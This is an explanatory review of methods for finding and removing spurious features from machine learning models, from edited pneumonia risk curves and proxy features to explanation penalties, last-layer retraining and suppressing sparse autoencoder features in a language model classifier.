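They began with age. The predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger. The drop might have been due to the small number of patients that old, or people who live that long may be unusually robust. The group couldn't tell which, but decided that denying care to very old people would be the worse mistake, so they raised the predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004. The edit affected 28 patients in their sample, and the model wrongly classed two more survivors among them as likely to die. The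 tool also showed that a disproportionate share of those affected were women, who live longer on average.

The predicted chance of dying also jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, so the group replaced the jump with a steady rise from 81. Caruana and colleagues had earlier suggested that the jump might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or that it might be an artefact of the model. Finally, the group deleted the asthma effect, which they called a conservative edit because asthma arguably ought to raise the predicted risk.

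The accuracy figures can't show whether these edits were right. The patients used to check the model had received the same kinds of treatment as those used to train it, so a model in which asthma lowers the predicted risk gets a better score. A correct edit to the asthma term should therefore lower the measured accuracy a little. The figures can still help catch edits that do far more damage than intended.

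Another physician edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's risk curve for breathing rate wobbled where the physician expected it to rise steadily. Replacing it with a straight line would have removed the wobble, but also a flat stretch that made medical sense, because asthma and similar conditions also speed up breathing. The physician instead used a tool that makes the smallest change needed to stop the curve from falling. For low blood pressure, where many readings were probably errors, the physician raised the predicted risk, preferring false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues point out that in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, the right edit might be to lower the predicted risk.

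People don't always agree on which parts of a model to edit. In one study, seven data scientists examined a model that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. It predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little more. Five of the seven thought this pattern made sense, since people with almost no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five changed it anyway, one because they thought a model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt. Another wouldn't have changed it without asking finance experts.

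One participant worried that anyone could draw whatever relationship they wanted. Another thought it more objective to keep retraining until the model learned the expected patterns. That seems doubtful, because someone still has to decide which patterns to expect, and retraining doesn't necessarily leave a record of that decision. The editing tool saves every change with a note of the reason, so an auditor can at least see what people did.

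### Why it can be better to keep a suspect feature during training

Most of the data scientists in that study normally dealt with odd patterns by changing the features and retraining. In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana instead advises keeping potentially offending features in the model, letting it "become as biased as it can be", and then deleting or editing those features' terms. If the features are removed before training, proxy features may absorb their effect.

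An invented example shows how. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma. Of those, 6% die, compared with 12% of the others. The records also say who uses an inhaler, which 80 of the asthmatics and 20 of the others do. Inhaler use has no link to survival beyond its link to asthma. A simple additive model, in percentage points, would learn

risk = 12 − 6 × asthma + 0 × inhaler

If the reviewer deletes the asthma term after training, every patient gets the average risk of 11.4%. If the reviewer removes asthma first and retrains, the model can predict risk only from inhaler use. Of the 100 inhaler users, 80 have a 6% risk and 20 have a 12% risk, so the model learns their average, 7.2%. For everyone else it learns 11.9%.

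| Patients | Number | Original model | Term deleted after training | Feature removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and inhaler | 80 | 6% | 11.4% | 7.2% |
| Asthma, no inhaler | 20 | 6% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| Inhaler, no asthma | 20 | 12% | 11.4% | 7.2% |
| Neither | 880 | 12% | 11.4% | 11.9% |

Suppose the hospital admits anyone with a risk above 10%. The retrained model sends home 80 of the 100 asthmatics, even though asthma is no longer one of its features. It also sends home 20 patients without asthma whom the original model would have admitted. A careful reviewer might notice that inhalers seem to protect people, but the pattern would be harder to spot if ten features each carried a small part of it.

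The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns that when developers drop a legally protected feature such as race from a hiring model, related features can take its place, which may be illegal indirect discrimination. Removing the influence of everything related to race would avoid this but could make the model much less accurate. It would also discard information such as an applicant's degree, which an employer may be allowed to consider if it is relevant to the job.

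### Where that advice fails

Editing works in the example because the model assigned the whole effect to asthma. If every asthmatic used an inhaler and nobody else did, the data couldn't separate the two. A model that subtracted 3 points for each would fit as well as one that subtracted 6 for asthma alone, but deleting the asthma term from the first model would remove only half of the effect. The pneumonia records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and the model could have assigned some of the effect to those features. Reviewers therefore need to check the curves of related features and any terms that combine asthma with another feature.

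Leaked features should be removed before training. Suppose the records included a code that staff enter only after a patient dies. The model could predict almost every death from the code, so the other curves would capture very little. Deleting the code's term afterwards would leave a model that had learned hardly anything about pneumonia.

Some models have no term to delete. In a neural network, the effect of asthma is spread over many weights that also do other things. In a 2020 tutorial, Caruana recommends editable models to people who train their own, but accepts that they aren't always an option. Someone may have been given a trained model, lack the training data, or have to use a particular kind of model. A model that people can't read may still have the same faults as one they can. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) note in *GAM CHANGER*, an earlier paper on the editing tool, that random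 forests and boosted trees, two kinds of model built from decision trees, learned the same drop in risk after age 100.

For a table of patient records, the team has two fairly simple substitutes for editing. It can keep asthma in training and then enter "no asthma" for every patient when the model makes predictions. In the example, this gives everyone a risk of 12%, but a more complicated model might behave strangely if it had rarely seen someone with an inhaler and chronic lung disease but no asthma. The team can also leave the asthmatic patients out of the training data, which was one of the repairs from the 1990s. The 900 remaining patients have a 12% risk with or without an inhaler, so the model has no protective effect to learn. This would work better here than removing the asthma column, though a model trained this way learns nothing about which asthmatics are in most danger.

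Developers can hold a feature such as asthma fixed when it has its own column in a table, but images have no such columns. *Fair Visual Recognition via Intervention with Proxy Features* (2022) proposes attaching a simple artificial feature to each training image, so that the model learns the unwanted information from that feature and not from the picture. The developers then neutralise the artificial feature when they test the model. At first the model didn't reliably learn the information from the artificial feature, so they had to modify the training to make the model rely on it more. Developers can also use an explanation penalty to discourage the model from using part of an image.

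A team may also want to keep a proxy feature that is useful for legitimate reasons. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) considers a feature that helps a lender judge applicants but also reveals their age, which the lender is not allowed to use. It proposes training a separate adjuster that weakens the feature's link to age while preserving as much of its predictive value as possible. The lending model sees only the adjusted version, and nobody has to supply an applicant's age once the adjuster is trained.

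### A spurious feature can improve predictions

Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the other features contain everything needed to get the right answer. This happens because of how training chooses between models that fit the data equally well.

In their smallest example, the answer depends on two legitimate features, z₁ and z₂, and the spurious feature s is a mixture of them:

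y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

The number α is fixed, but the model is not given its value. The only training case has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this case perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training produces the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as common training methods tend to do.

Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2. It gives z₂ a weight of 0, because the training case contains no information about it. With s, the weights on z₁ and s have to add up to 2. Giving each a weight of 1 makes the sum of squares 2, whereas putting everything on z₁ would make it 4. The model therefore predicts

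z₁ + s = z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂

The spurious feature has given the model a guess about z₂. Whether the guess is any good depends on α. For a new case with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, the right answer is 2, and the two models predict:

| | α = 2 | α = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping s | 2, exactly right | −2, wrong by 4 |
| Removing s | 0, wrong by 2 | 0, wrong by 2 |

Keeping s is better whenever α is between 0 and 4. The training case looks the same for every value of α, so nobody could tell from it whether to remove s. An explanation wouldn't help either, because it would correctly show that the model relies on s whether α is 2 or −2. The reviewer would need to know how s relates to the other features in cases unlike the training data.

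Removal can also help some people and harm others. Suppose there is a third legitimate feature, z₃, also with a true weight of 2, and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. If the model that keeps s is trained on one case where only z₁ is present, its effective weights on z₁, z₂ and z₃ are 2, 2 and −2. It makes perfect predictions for people who differ from the training case only in z₂, and very bad ones for people who differ in z₃. Removing s would make predictions worse for the first group and better for the second.

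Khani and Liang prove that removing the problematic feature s can raise or lower the error, depending on the other features, even when the data is balanced so that s and the answer are unrelated in both the training and test sets.

### Who gains and who loses

Real models are more complicated than this, but Khani and Liang found similar effects in three experiments. In one, a small neural network learned from 1,000 photographs of celebrities to say whether someone was wearing lipstick. It also received a separate yes-or-no input for earrings, the spurious feature. These are average accuracies over 50 runs:

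| Group | Share of photographs | With earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

Removing the earrings input lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point, but accuracy rose by almost 26 points for people with earrings and no lipstick and fell by almost 11 for people with both. The input had been improving the model's predictions for people who fitted the usual pattern and worsening them for those who didn't. A reviewer who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen a small loss and perhaps put the input back.

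The new model was also harder to mislead. When the researchers counted a prediction as right only if it was right for both possible values of the earrings input, the original model's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 66.7%. The new model didn't use that input, so its accuracy stayed at 82.5%. However, the photographs it used still showed the earrings, so this test doesn't show that they had no effect on its predictions.

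Another experiment used a model that detects toxic comments. The researchers hid 17 words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "Chinese", from the model so that it couldn't treat them as insults. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. For harmless comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points, but for toxic ones it fell by 40. A website that hid these words from its model would therefore delete fewer harmless comments but miss more abuse.

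Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because a remark can be abusive about one group and harmless about another. The score may also fall partly because the model stops repeating mistakes in the labels, which would not be a real loss. The researchers found biased labels in the data, such as a comment marked toxic for saying that a user was gay.

These experiments used small training sets of 1,000 labelled celebrity images and 500 labelled comments. In a third experiment, with handwritten digits, the difference between keeping and removing the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. This makes sense because more data further constrain what the model learns. Teams with little data therefore have the most reason to test a removal before relying on it.

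Khani and Liang also tried to remove the feature without losing accuracy. They trained a model with the earrings input, used it to label 50,000 more photographs, and trained a second model without that input on those labels. The second model was right 83.2% of the time, almost as often as the first. For people with earrings but no lipstick, it was right 58.7% of the time, far more often than the first model.

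This approach may suit a reviewer who objects because the feature will be missing or unreliable in use, but it is less suitable if the objection is legal or moral. In the mathematical version, the second model makes the same predictions as the first because it has learned to reconstruct the removed feature from the others. If that feature were race, the approach would deliberately replace it with proxies.

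### Removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another

Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. Khani and Liang give an example with a single training case, where the answer is 2 and two spurious features and one legitimate feature all equal 1. The model gives each feature a weight of 2/3. If a reviewer removes one of the spurious features, the weights of the other spurious feature and the legitimate feature both rise to 1.

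They found the same in the lipstick experiment, with hair colour as a second spurious input.

| | Hair colour and earrings | Earrings only |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 83.9% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy if predictions must be right for either earrings value | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick | 37.0% | 33.3% |

After hair colour was removed, changing the earrings input reduced performance more than before, and the model did even worse for the group it already served worst. The differences are small, but a reviewer who objected only to hair colour would have made the model slightly worse for that group, whose results mattered most.

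The crowd workers who deleted words avoided this problem because they looked at new explanations after each round. Reviewers who already know of several spurious features can try removing them together. Otherwise they should at least check how much weight the known ones have gained.

### How to decide

The easiest thing to check is whether a feature will be available when the model makes real predictions. If it won't be, or if it records something that happens after the outcome, the team should remove it before training.

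A legal prohibition also rules out using the feature in the finished model, but it doesn't determine how to remove it. At one data scientist's company, a legal compliance team inspects the model's behaviour and decides which features to exclude. Such a team would also need to decide whether the law allows training with the feature if someone deletes its term before the model is used. If the law forbids this too, the team has to remove the feature before training and look for proxies afterwards.

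When the law allows a feature, the reviewer should ask how it will affect the decision the model informs. Caruana points out that the asthma pattern is useful to an insurer that only needs to know how many patients will survive, because the insurer won't change their treatment. The same pattern is dangerous to a hospital deciding whom to admit. A team could reasonably keep the asthma term for the insurer and delete or reverse it for the hospital, even though both models come from the same data.

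Whether removing a feature achieves anything depends on its proxies. One way to measure a feature's importance is to remove it, retrain the model, and see how much accuracy falls. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, a guide to this method, warns that the result depends on which other features remain. Because a proxy can hide the loss, it helps to also change the feature in the original model and measure how much the predictions move. If they move a lot but accuracy hardly falls after retraining, other features have probably replaced it, as they did for the telephone customers' total charges.

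The team can also train a model to predict the removed feature from the remaining ones. In the inhaler example, such a model would identify 80 of the 100 asthmatics and wrongly flag 20 other patients, which is accurate enough for the asthma effect to remain almost unchanged. Editing the term or leaving out the affected patients would then be better than removing the column.

The team should measure the effect of removal on each group and weight the results by how common each group will be where the model is used. In the lipstick experiment, removing the earrings input lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point because people who fitted the usual pattern were so common in the photographs. If the four groups were equally common in use and accuracy within each stayed the same, removing the input would raise overall accuracy by about 4.3 points.

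## Which training settings can be changed instead, and how well does that work?

When a team can't delete a feature, or a proxy would replace it, the team can instead keep the inputs and change the training cases, the objective, the kind of model or the settings of the training procedure. Of the 22 approaches in the table in Teso and colleagues' survey, ten add a term to the objective and six change the data.

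### Turning a correction into new training cases

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, introduced CAIPI, which converts a reviewer's objection into new training cases. It works in a loop:

1. Train the model on the cases labelled so far.
2. Pick an unlabelled case, usually one the model is unsure about.
3. Show the user the case, the model's prediction and a LIME explanation.
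4. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the right label. If it is right for the wrong reason, the user marks the features that shouldn't have counted.
5. For each marked feature, make a few copies of the case in which that feature has a different value, and give the copies the same label.
6. Add the case and its copies to the training data, and start again.

In the complaint "Slow rude staff at Leeds", for example, the user marks "Leeds", and the software adds copies that mention York, Hull and Derby instead, all labelled as complaints. The model has to recognise complaints that don't mention Leeds, so the other words gain weight. But if every Leeds message in the original data is a complaint, that is still true after the copies are added. To break the link completely, the team also needs to add harmless messages from other branches with "Leeds" inserted.

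Teso and Kersting tested the copying step on photographs of clothing. They added a small grey patch to a corner of each image. The patch's shade indicated the type of clothing in the training images but was random in the test images.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| One altered copy per image | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| Three altered copies | 92.2% | 85.1% |
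| Five altered copies | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Explanation penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

The first copy of each image produced most of the improvement, so much of the benefit is available without using five copies, which make the training set six times as large. Training accuracy fell as test accuracy rose, so a team that had only data with the telltale patches would have concluded that the corrections were harming the model.

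This was close to a best case. A grey patch is easy to find and change, whereas a patient's position in an X-ray is hard to change. The corrections came from a simulated user who found every irrelevant feature and never made a mistake. The only people in the study were 17 students, who made no corrections themselves but watched prepared training sessions and said whether they trusted the result.

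### Reweighting and relabelling

If the data already contain exceptions to the spurious link, the team can make them count for more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 X-rays include these four groups:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 450 | 50 |
| Healthy lung | 50 | 450 |

A model that uses only the presence of a drain is right 90% of the time. If each image in the two small groups gets a weight of 9, all four groups have the same total weight, and the drain no longer predicts the label.

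However, the model now depends heavily on 100 images. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each image's weight. Here it is 1,800² / 9,000 = 360, so the estimates are roughly as noisy as they would be with 360 equally weighted images. Reweighting also requires someone to record which images show a drain. If every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain, there would be no collapsed-lung images without drains to give more weight to. The builders of the COVID-19 detectors had this kind of problem.

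Users can relabel an influential training example if its label is wrong, as in some of the methods that Teso and colleagues survey. This would help with the comment that annotators marked as toxic because it said a user was gay, but not with the drains, where every label is correct.

### What healthcare experts did with the training data

People who know the field may be able to improve the data without knowing much about machine learning. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) tested this with a diabetes model trained on records of Pima Indian women. The full dataset has 768 patients and many suspicious zeros, some of which probably stand for missing measurements. Participants could exclude features or limit their range, for example by dropping patients over 80. They could also let software correct problems such as extreme values. The system then retrained the model and updated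 the explanations.

In the first study, 70 healthcare experts had 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible. One group saw explanations of the data, such as the distribution of each feature and a quality score. Another saw explanations of the model, namely its most important features and some decision rules. A third group saw both.

The group with both kinds of explanation reached significantly higher accuracy than either of the others, and 16 of its 18 members improved on the original model. The groups with one kind of explanation didn't differ significantly from each other. The three groups also didn't differ significantly in trust or in how well people understood the system, though those with both kinds found the task more demanding.

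The gains in accuracy are hard to interpret. Participants could retrain as often as they liked, saw the test accuracy each time and kept their best attempt. If the test set held a fifth of the patients, one more correct prediction would have raised accuracy by about 0.65 points and counted as an improvement. The test patients also came from the same source as the training patients, so a higher score doesn't show that anyone removed a spurious feature. Every group saw explanations of some kind, so the study doesn't show how well people would have done without any.

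Dropout may also have affected the results. The researchers excluded 22 of the 92 people recruited because those people didn't complete the tasks or the questions. The group given both kinds of explanation ended up the smallest. If the harder task drove people away, those who remained may have been unusually persistent.

Interviews with 30 other experts in the second study help to explain the results. Sixteen said that explanations of the model alone were insufficient or gave them nothing to act on. One had seen accuracy rise after a change but said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher". The experts already had opinions about which measurements matter in diabetes, so they learned little from a list of important features, whereas a graph full of impossible zeros showed them a problem they could fix. Several feared making the model worse by mistake, and four suggested that a group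 of colleagues approve changes.

### Penalising the explanation

A team that can mark a spurious feature but can't easily alter it can add an explanation penalty to the training objective. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the best-known version:

loss = −Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ) + λ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log pₖ(xₙ))² + a small penalty on large weights

The first term is the usual prediction error, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the right answer yₙ for each case xₙ. In the second term, Aₙd is 1 if a person has marked feature d as irrelevant in case n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative, or input gradient, measures how much the log probabilities of the possible answers would change if that feature changed slightly. Squaring it penalises sensitivity in either direction, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

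The penalty applies only to features marked as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on the relevant ones, because a model that is already sure of its answer should have small gradients everywhere. People can mark different features in each example, so the penalty can cover a tag whose position varies from image to image. It also discourages the model from using a marked feature without forbidding it, so the method can tolerate some marking mistakes.

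### Choosing λ

An invented example shows what λ does. A model estimates the severity of a disease, y, from a lung measurement z and the shade of a hospital tag s, all scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In the training data, the shade equals the severity exactly, while the lung measurement has a correlation of 0.8 with it. The model's prediction is az + bs. Its gradient with respect to the tag is simply b, so with squared error the training objective is

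average error + λb²

The solution is b = 0.36 / (0.36 + λ) and a = 0.8(1 − b). The last column below gives the error at a hospital where the shade is random.

| λ | Weight on lung (a) | Weight on tag (b) | Error on similar data | Error at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.004 | 1.69 |
| 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 3.24 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
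| 36 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

With a small λ, the model barely changes, and its error at the new hospital is above 1, which is the error from guessing the average severity for everyone. With a large λ, the model relies almost entirely on the lungs.

Developers normally choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. Here that would select λ = 0, because the held-out data contain the same misleading tag. Ross and colleagues point out this problem and suggest raising λ until the error and the penalty are about equal. In their experiments, missing the right value by a factor of ten made little difference. Applied to the finished model in the table, the rule gives λ = 0.36, where both terms equal 0.09. At that setting, the error at the new hospital is still about twice what it would be with a larger λ. Even a small set of external test data would be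 a better basis for choosing λ.

A very large λ does no harm in this example, but it can stop a neural network from learning to predict. A network that gives the same answer to every input has zero input gradients, so its penalty is zero. Ross and colleagues found that when λ was so large that prediction error barely affected the loss, their model did no better than random guessing.

### The first experiments

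The 2017 tests used planted faults. In one, the researchers added grey squares to pictures of handwritten digits. Each square's shade depended on the digit in training but was random in testing. Their network was right on 96% of ordinary test digits but only 55% of those with the squares. When the researchers marked the squares and penalised the network for relying on them, accuracy returned to about the level for ordinary digits.

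Another dataset combined measurements of flowers with measurements of tumours, so that either set could predict the answer. Average accuracy was 92%, but it dropped to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test cases. A model trained with a penalty on those measurements did almost equally well with and without them.

Marking features takes time, so the researchers also tested how many cases people would need to mark. They used a set of tiny coloured images that could be classified by either of two rules. Marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, switched the model from one rule to the other. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some marked images. When there was little data, penalising the model for relying on the easier rule's pixels lowered accuracy, because the other rule was harder to learn.

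When nobody knows which features to mark, the team can train a model, penalise the features it relied on most, and train again. Repeating this produces a series of models that use different features, and an expert can choose between them. On the digits, the second model recovered normal accuracy, but by the last round some models were using the squares again. On the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, test accuracy was unstable.

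These results show that the penalty can work when people know exactly where the spurious feature is and a good alternative exists, but not that it works when the marking is rough or the alternative is weak. A penalty can also improve the explanation without making the model depend less on the feature.

### Explanation-guided training on external data

More recently, *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on data from sources they weren't trained on. It trained each model on one of four collections of photographs showing the same five kinds of object and tested it on the other three, which gives twelve comparisons. Its method, ALIGN, trains a second network to mark the part of each image that matters, and penalises the main model when its Grad-CAM heat map differs from the marked area. The other three methods in this table also use explanations during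 training.

| Method | Average accuracy over the twelve tests | Tests where it beat ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.6% | – |
| ALIGN | 65.9% | 8 |
| DRE | 64.2% | 7 |
| SGT | 63.4% | 7 |
| SGDrop | 60.5% | 2 |

ALIGN's average gain is just 1.3 points, and its results vary a lot, with a gain of 6.6 points in one test and a loss of 7.6 in another. On average, the other three methods did slightly or clearly worse than ordinary training.

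The quality of the marking seems to matter. Hong and colleagues also tried masks from a general-purpose tool that divides images into objects. With these masks, accuracy was between 0.1 and 2.7 points lower than in training without guidance on all four photo collections, although the researchers write that the masks improved performance. The masks sometimes outlined the surroundings and missed the object, so the penalty would have pushed the model toward the background.

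ALIGN doesn't need a reviewer to mark anything, which saves work but leaves out what the reviewer knows. The second network selects areas that let the main model predict the label confidently. If every X-ray of a young child carried a hospital tag, the tag would let the model do that, so the second network could select it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, report larger gains from altering images. If a model recognises a goose by one part of its body, their software looks for the regions that, if removed, would push the prediction toward a similar bird, such as a coot. It replaces those regions with blur or plain colour and trains the model on the altered image, still labelled "goose". The model then has to use the rest of the bird. Accuracy improved by 5.70% on a standard set of photographs and by 18.04% on a set of artistic renditions. The training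 makes a model less dependent on any single clue, which helps if the clue is spurious, but it does not distinguish spurious clues, such as a hospital tag, from valid ones, such as a goose's head.

### Constraining the shape of the model

Sometimes the reviewer accepts a feature but objects to the direction of its effect. A monotonic constraint forces the prediction to move in only one direction as the feature increases. For a lender, it might require that

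risk(m + 1 missed payments, everything else the same) ≥ risk(m missed payments, everything else the same)

for every applicant. Software that builds decision trees can enforce this by rejecting any split of the data that would violate it.

Suppose a lender has these records:

| Missed payments | Customers | Defaults | Observed risk | Risk with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 4% |
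| 1 | 300 | 27 | 9% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 7 | 7% | 8.5% |
| 3 or more | 100 | 15 | 15% | 15% |

An unconstrained model could learn that missing a second payment makes a customer safer. If predicted risk can't fall as missed payments increase, the closest fit gives the two middle groups a single default rate, based on their combined 34 defaults among 400 customers. This constraint reduces accuracy very little, and the dip in the default rate was probably noise, since two more defaults would have removed it. Applicants also no longer gain by missing a payment.

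Using the constraint means assuming that the expected direction is right for everyone. If the lender offers a repayment plan after the second missed payment, the dip may be real. A constraint on debt would also remove a pattern that most of the data scientists in the loan study found sensible, in which people with almost no debt repaid less often than those with a little more.

Constraining one feature doesn't constrain its proxies. In the earlier pneumonia example, a rule that asthma may not lower the predicted risk would have the same result as removing asthma before training, so the team would also need to constrain inhaler use.

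### Regularisation and stopping time

Regularisation is any pressure during training toward simpler models, usually a penalty on large weights. The penalty doesn't distinguish spurious features from legitimate ones, so increasing it won't necessarily stop a model from relying on a spurious one. Suppose that in the only training case the answer is 2, a legitimate feature equals 1 and a spurious feature equals 2. If training fits the case exactly and minimises the sum of squared weights, the weights are 0.4 and 0.8, so the spurious feature supplies 1.6 of the answer. If it minimises the sum of absolute weights, which favours using few features, the spurious feature supplies all of it. Under both penalties, the model relies more on the spurious feature because its larger value needs less weight to produce the same output.

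*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) states that regularisation can improve performance outside the training data if it penalises the shortcut more than the pattern that generalises. An explanation penalty is designed to meet this condition, whereas a general penalty on weights meets it only by chance.

Training can also penalise errors that vary with the source of the data. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) tested such a method on intensive-care data, without using explanations. It helped on some of the new sources, and most on those that differed most from the training data. For these sources, however, a model trained on relatively few local patients would have done as well, so collecting local data might be the better remedy.

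The type of regularisation can determine whether other remedies work. Teso and Kersting applied CAIPI to the tiny coloured images with two possible rules. With a penalty on squared weights, the corrections had little effect, and the model learned neither rule well. With a penalty on absolute weights, the corrections moved the model clearly toward the intended rule. This penalty favours models that use few features, which suits these rules because each involved only a few comparisons between pixels.

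Changing when training stops raises similar problems. Networks often learn strong, simple patterns early, so stopping sooner may leave a model that relies almost entirely on the tag. Training for longer may only help it memorise the few cases where the tag misleads. Developers usually stop when accuracy on held-out data no longer improves, but if those data contain the same tag, this will lead them to stop at the wrong time, just as it would lead them to choose the wrong λ.

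### Training again with another random seed

The simplest setting to change is the seed. Changing it can reorder the features, as it did in the breast cancer models. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) trained five networks for each of several online courses, varying only the seed. The importance of individual features differed widely among the five networks. Changing the explanation method's seed instead made much less difference, and almost none for two courses.

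Both are still worth checking, because explanation methods that rely on random sampling can give different scores for the same model and case, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that even a difference that comes from the training run isn't conclusive evidence that two models work differently.

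If equally accurate runs really do rely on different features, a team can train several and keep one that passes a direct test, such as pasting in the tag. Suppose that one run in five is sound. Ten runs then have an 89% chance of including at least one sound model. But if the test wrongly passes 10% of flawed models and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones, a model that passes has only a 69% chance of being sound:

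(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

Changing the seed sometimes doesn't help. On the tiny coloured images, Ross and colleagues found that ordinary training produced a model that used the same rule every time they restarted it. They had to add the explanation penalty to get a model that used the other rule. Trying another seed is reasonable if the fault appears in only some runs, but the team has to train several models to find that out.

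### When retraining the last layer is enough

A neural network's earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, and its last layer combines these into a prediction. If the earlier layers already detect the signs of disease but the last layer gives too much weight to the drain, the team can retrain only the last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) is the best-known argument for this approach. ResNet-50, a common image model, has about 25 million weights, but a last layer for two classes has only about 4,000, so retraining it is quick and needs little data.

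The method needs a small set of data in which the spurious link doesn't hold, for instance equal numbers of patients with and without drains among both the sick and the healthy. It also assumes that the earlier layers learned to recognise the disease during the original training. That is plausible if some patients had no drain, because learning other signs of disease would then have improved the network's predictions. If drains and disease always coincided, the network may never have learned those signs, in which case reweighting its last layer won't make it recognise them.

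In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy for the group on which the model performs worst, but that the model remains susceptible to spurious features. A team should therefore repeat its direct tests after retraining the last layer, and retrain the whole network if the predictions still depend on the drain.

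### Suppressing internal features of a language model

Most of the remedies above need either someone to mark the spurious feature in the input or data in which the feature isn't linked to the label. But a language model may rely on something spread over a whole text, such as the gender of the person described, which nobody can mark as a word or two. Another option is to look for it inside the model with a sparse autoencoder. Many of the parts the autoencoder finds, here called internal features, respond to something a person can recognise.

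In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this in a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier built on a small language model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman.

SHIFT first estimates how much each internal feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy:

effect = m(x with the internal feature set to 0) − m(x)

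where m measures performance on a biography x. This left 67 internal features with a substantial effect. The researchers read passages of general text that activated each one, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. They set those 55 to zero and, in a further version, trained the classifier again on the same biased data with them still suppressed. They tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

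| Classifier | Correct profession | Answers that match gender | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 internal features suppressed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Suppressed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time. SHIFT came close to 50% without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, which reweighting and last-layer retraining would both have needed. This was possible because the language model had already learned about professions from other text. An X-ray model trained only on confounded images would not have that earlier training.

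Choosing which internal features to suppress by human judgement worked as well as choosing them with balanced data. When the researchers instead suppressed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, overall accuracy was the same, but accuracy for the worst-served group was lower, at 62.9%. Suppressing individual neurons worked much worse, and hardly any of those neurons had a recognisable meaning.

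This result comes from only one classifier on a small model, and the people who judged its internal features had set up the confusion between gender and profession themselves. The autoencoders also missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and a reviewer would not see a spurious signal in that remainder.

Later tests have automated the procedure. *SAEBench* (2025) replaces the human judge with software that selects the internal features to suppress, and scores the result as

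(accuracy after suppression − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this formula, suppression alone closed about 86% of the gap in the experiment above, because (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86.

The result depends on the autoencoder. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that autoencoders that preserved the language model's predictions about equally well could differ considerably on this test. *Aligned Training* (2026) compared a new method of training autoencoders with the standard one. The new method did better throughout on a small model. On a larger model, the standard method was slightly better when few internal features were active at a time, and worse when more were. Users must also choose how many features to suppress, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists settings from 2 to 500. A team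 using this remedy should therefore try more than one autoencoder and check the repaired model on texts where the spurious link doesn't hold.

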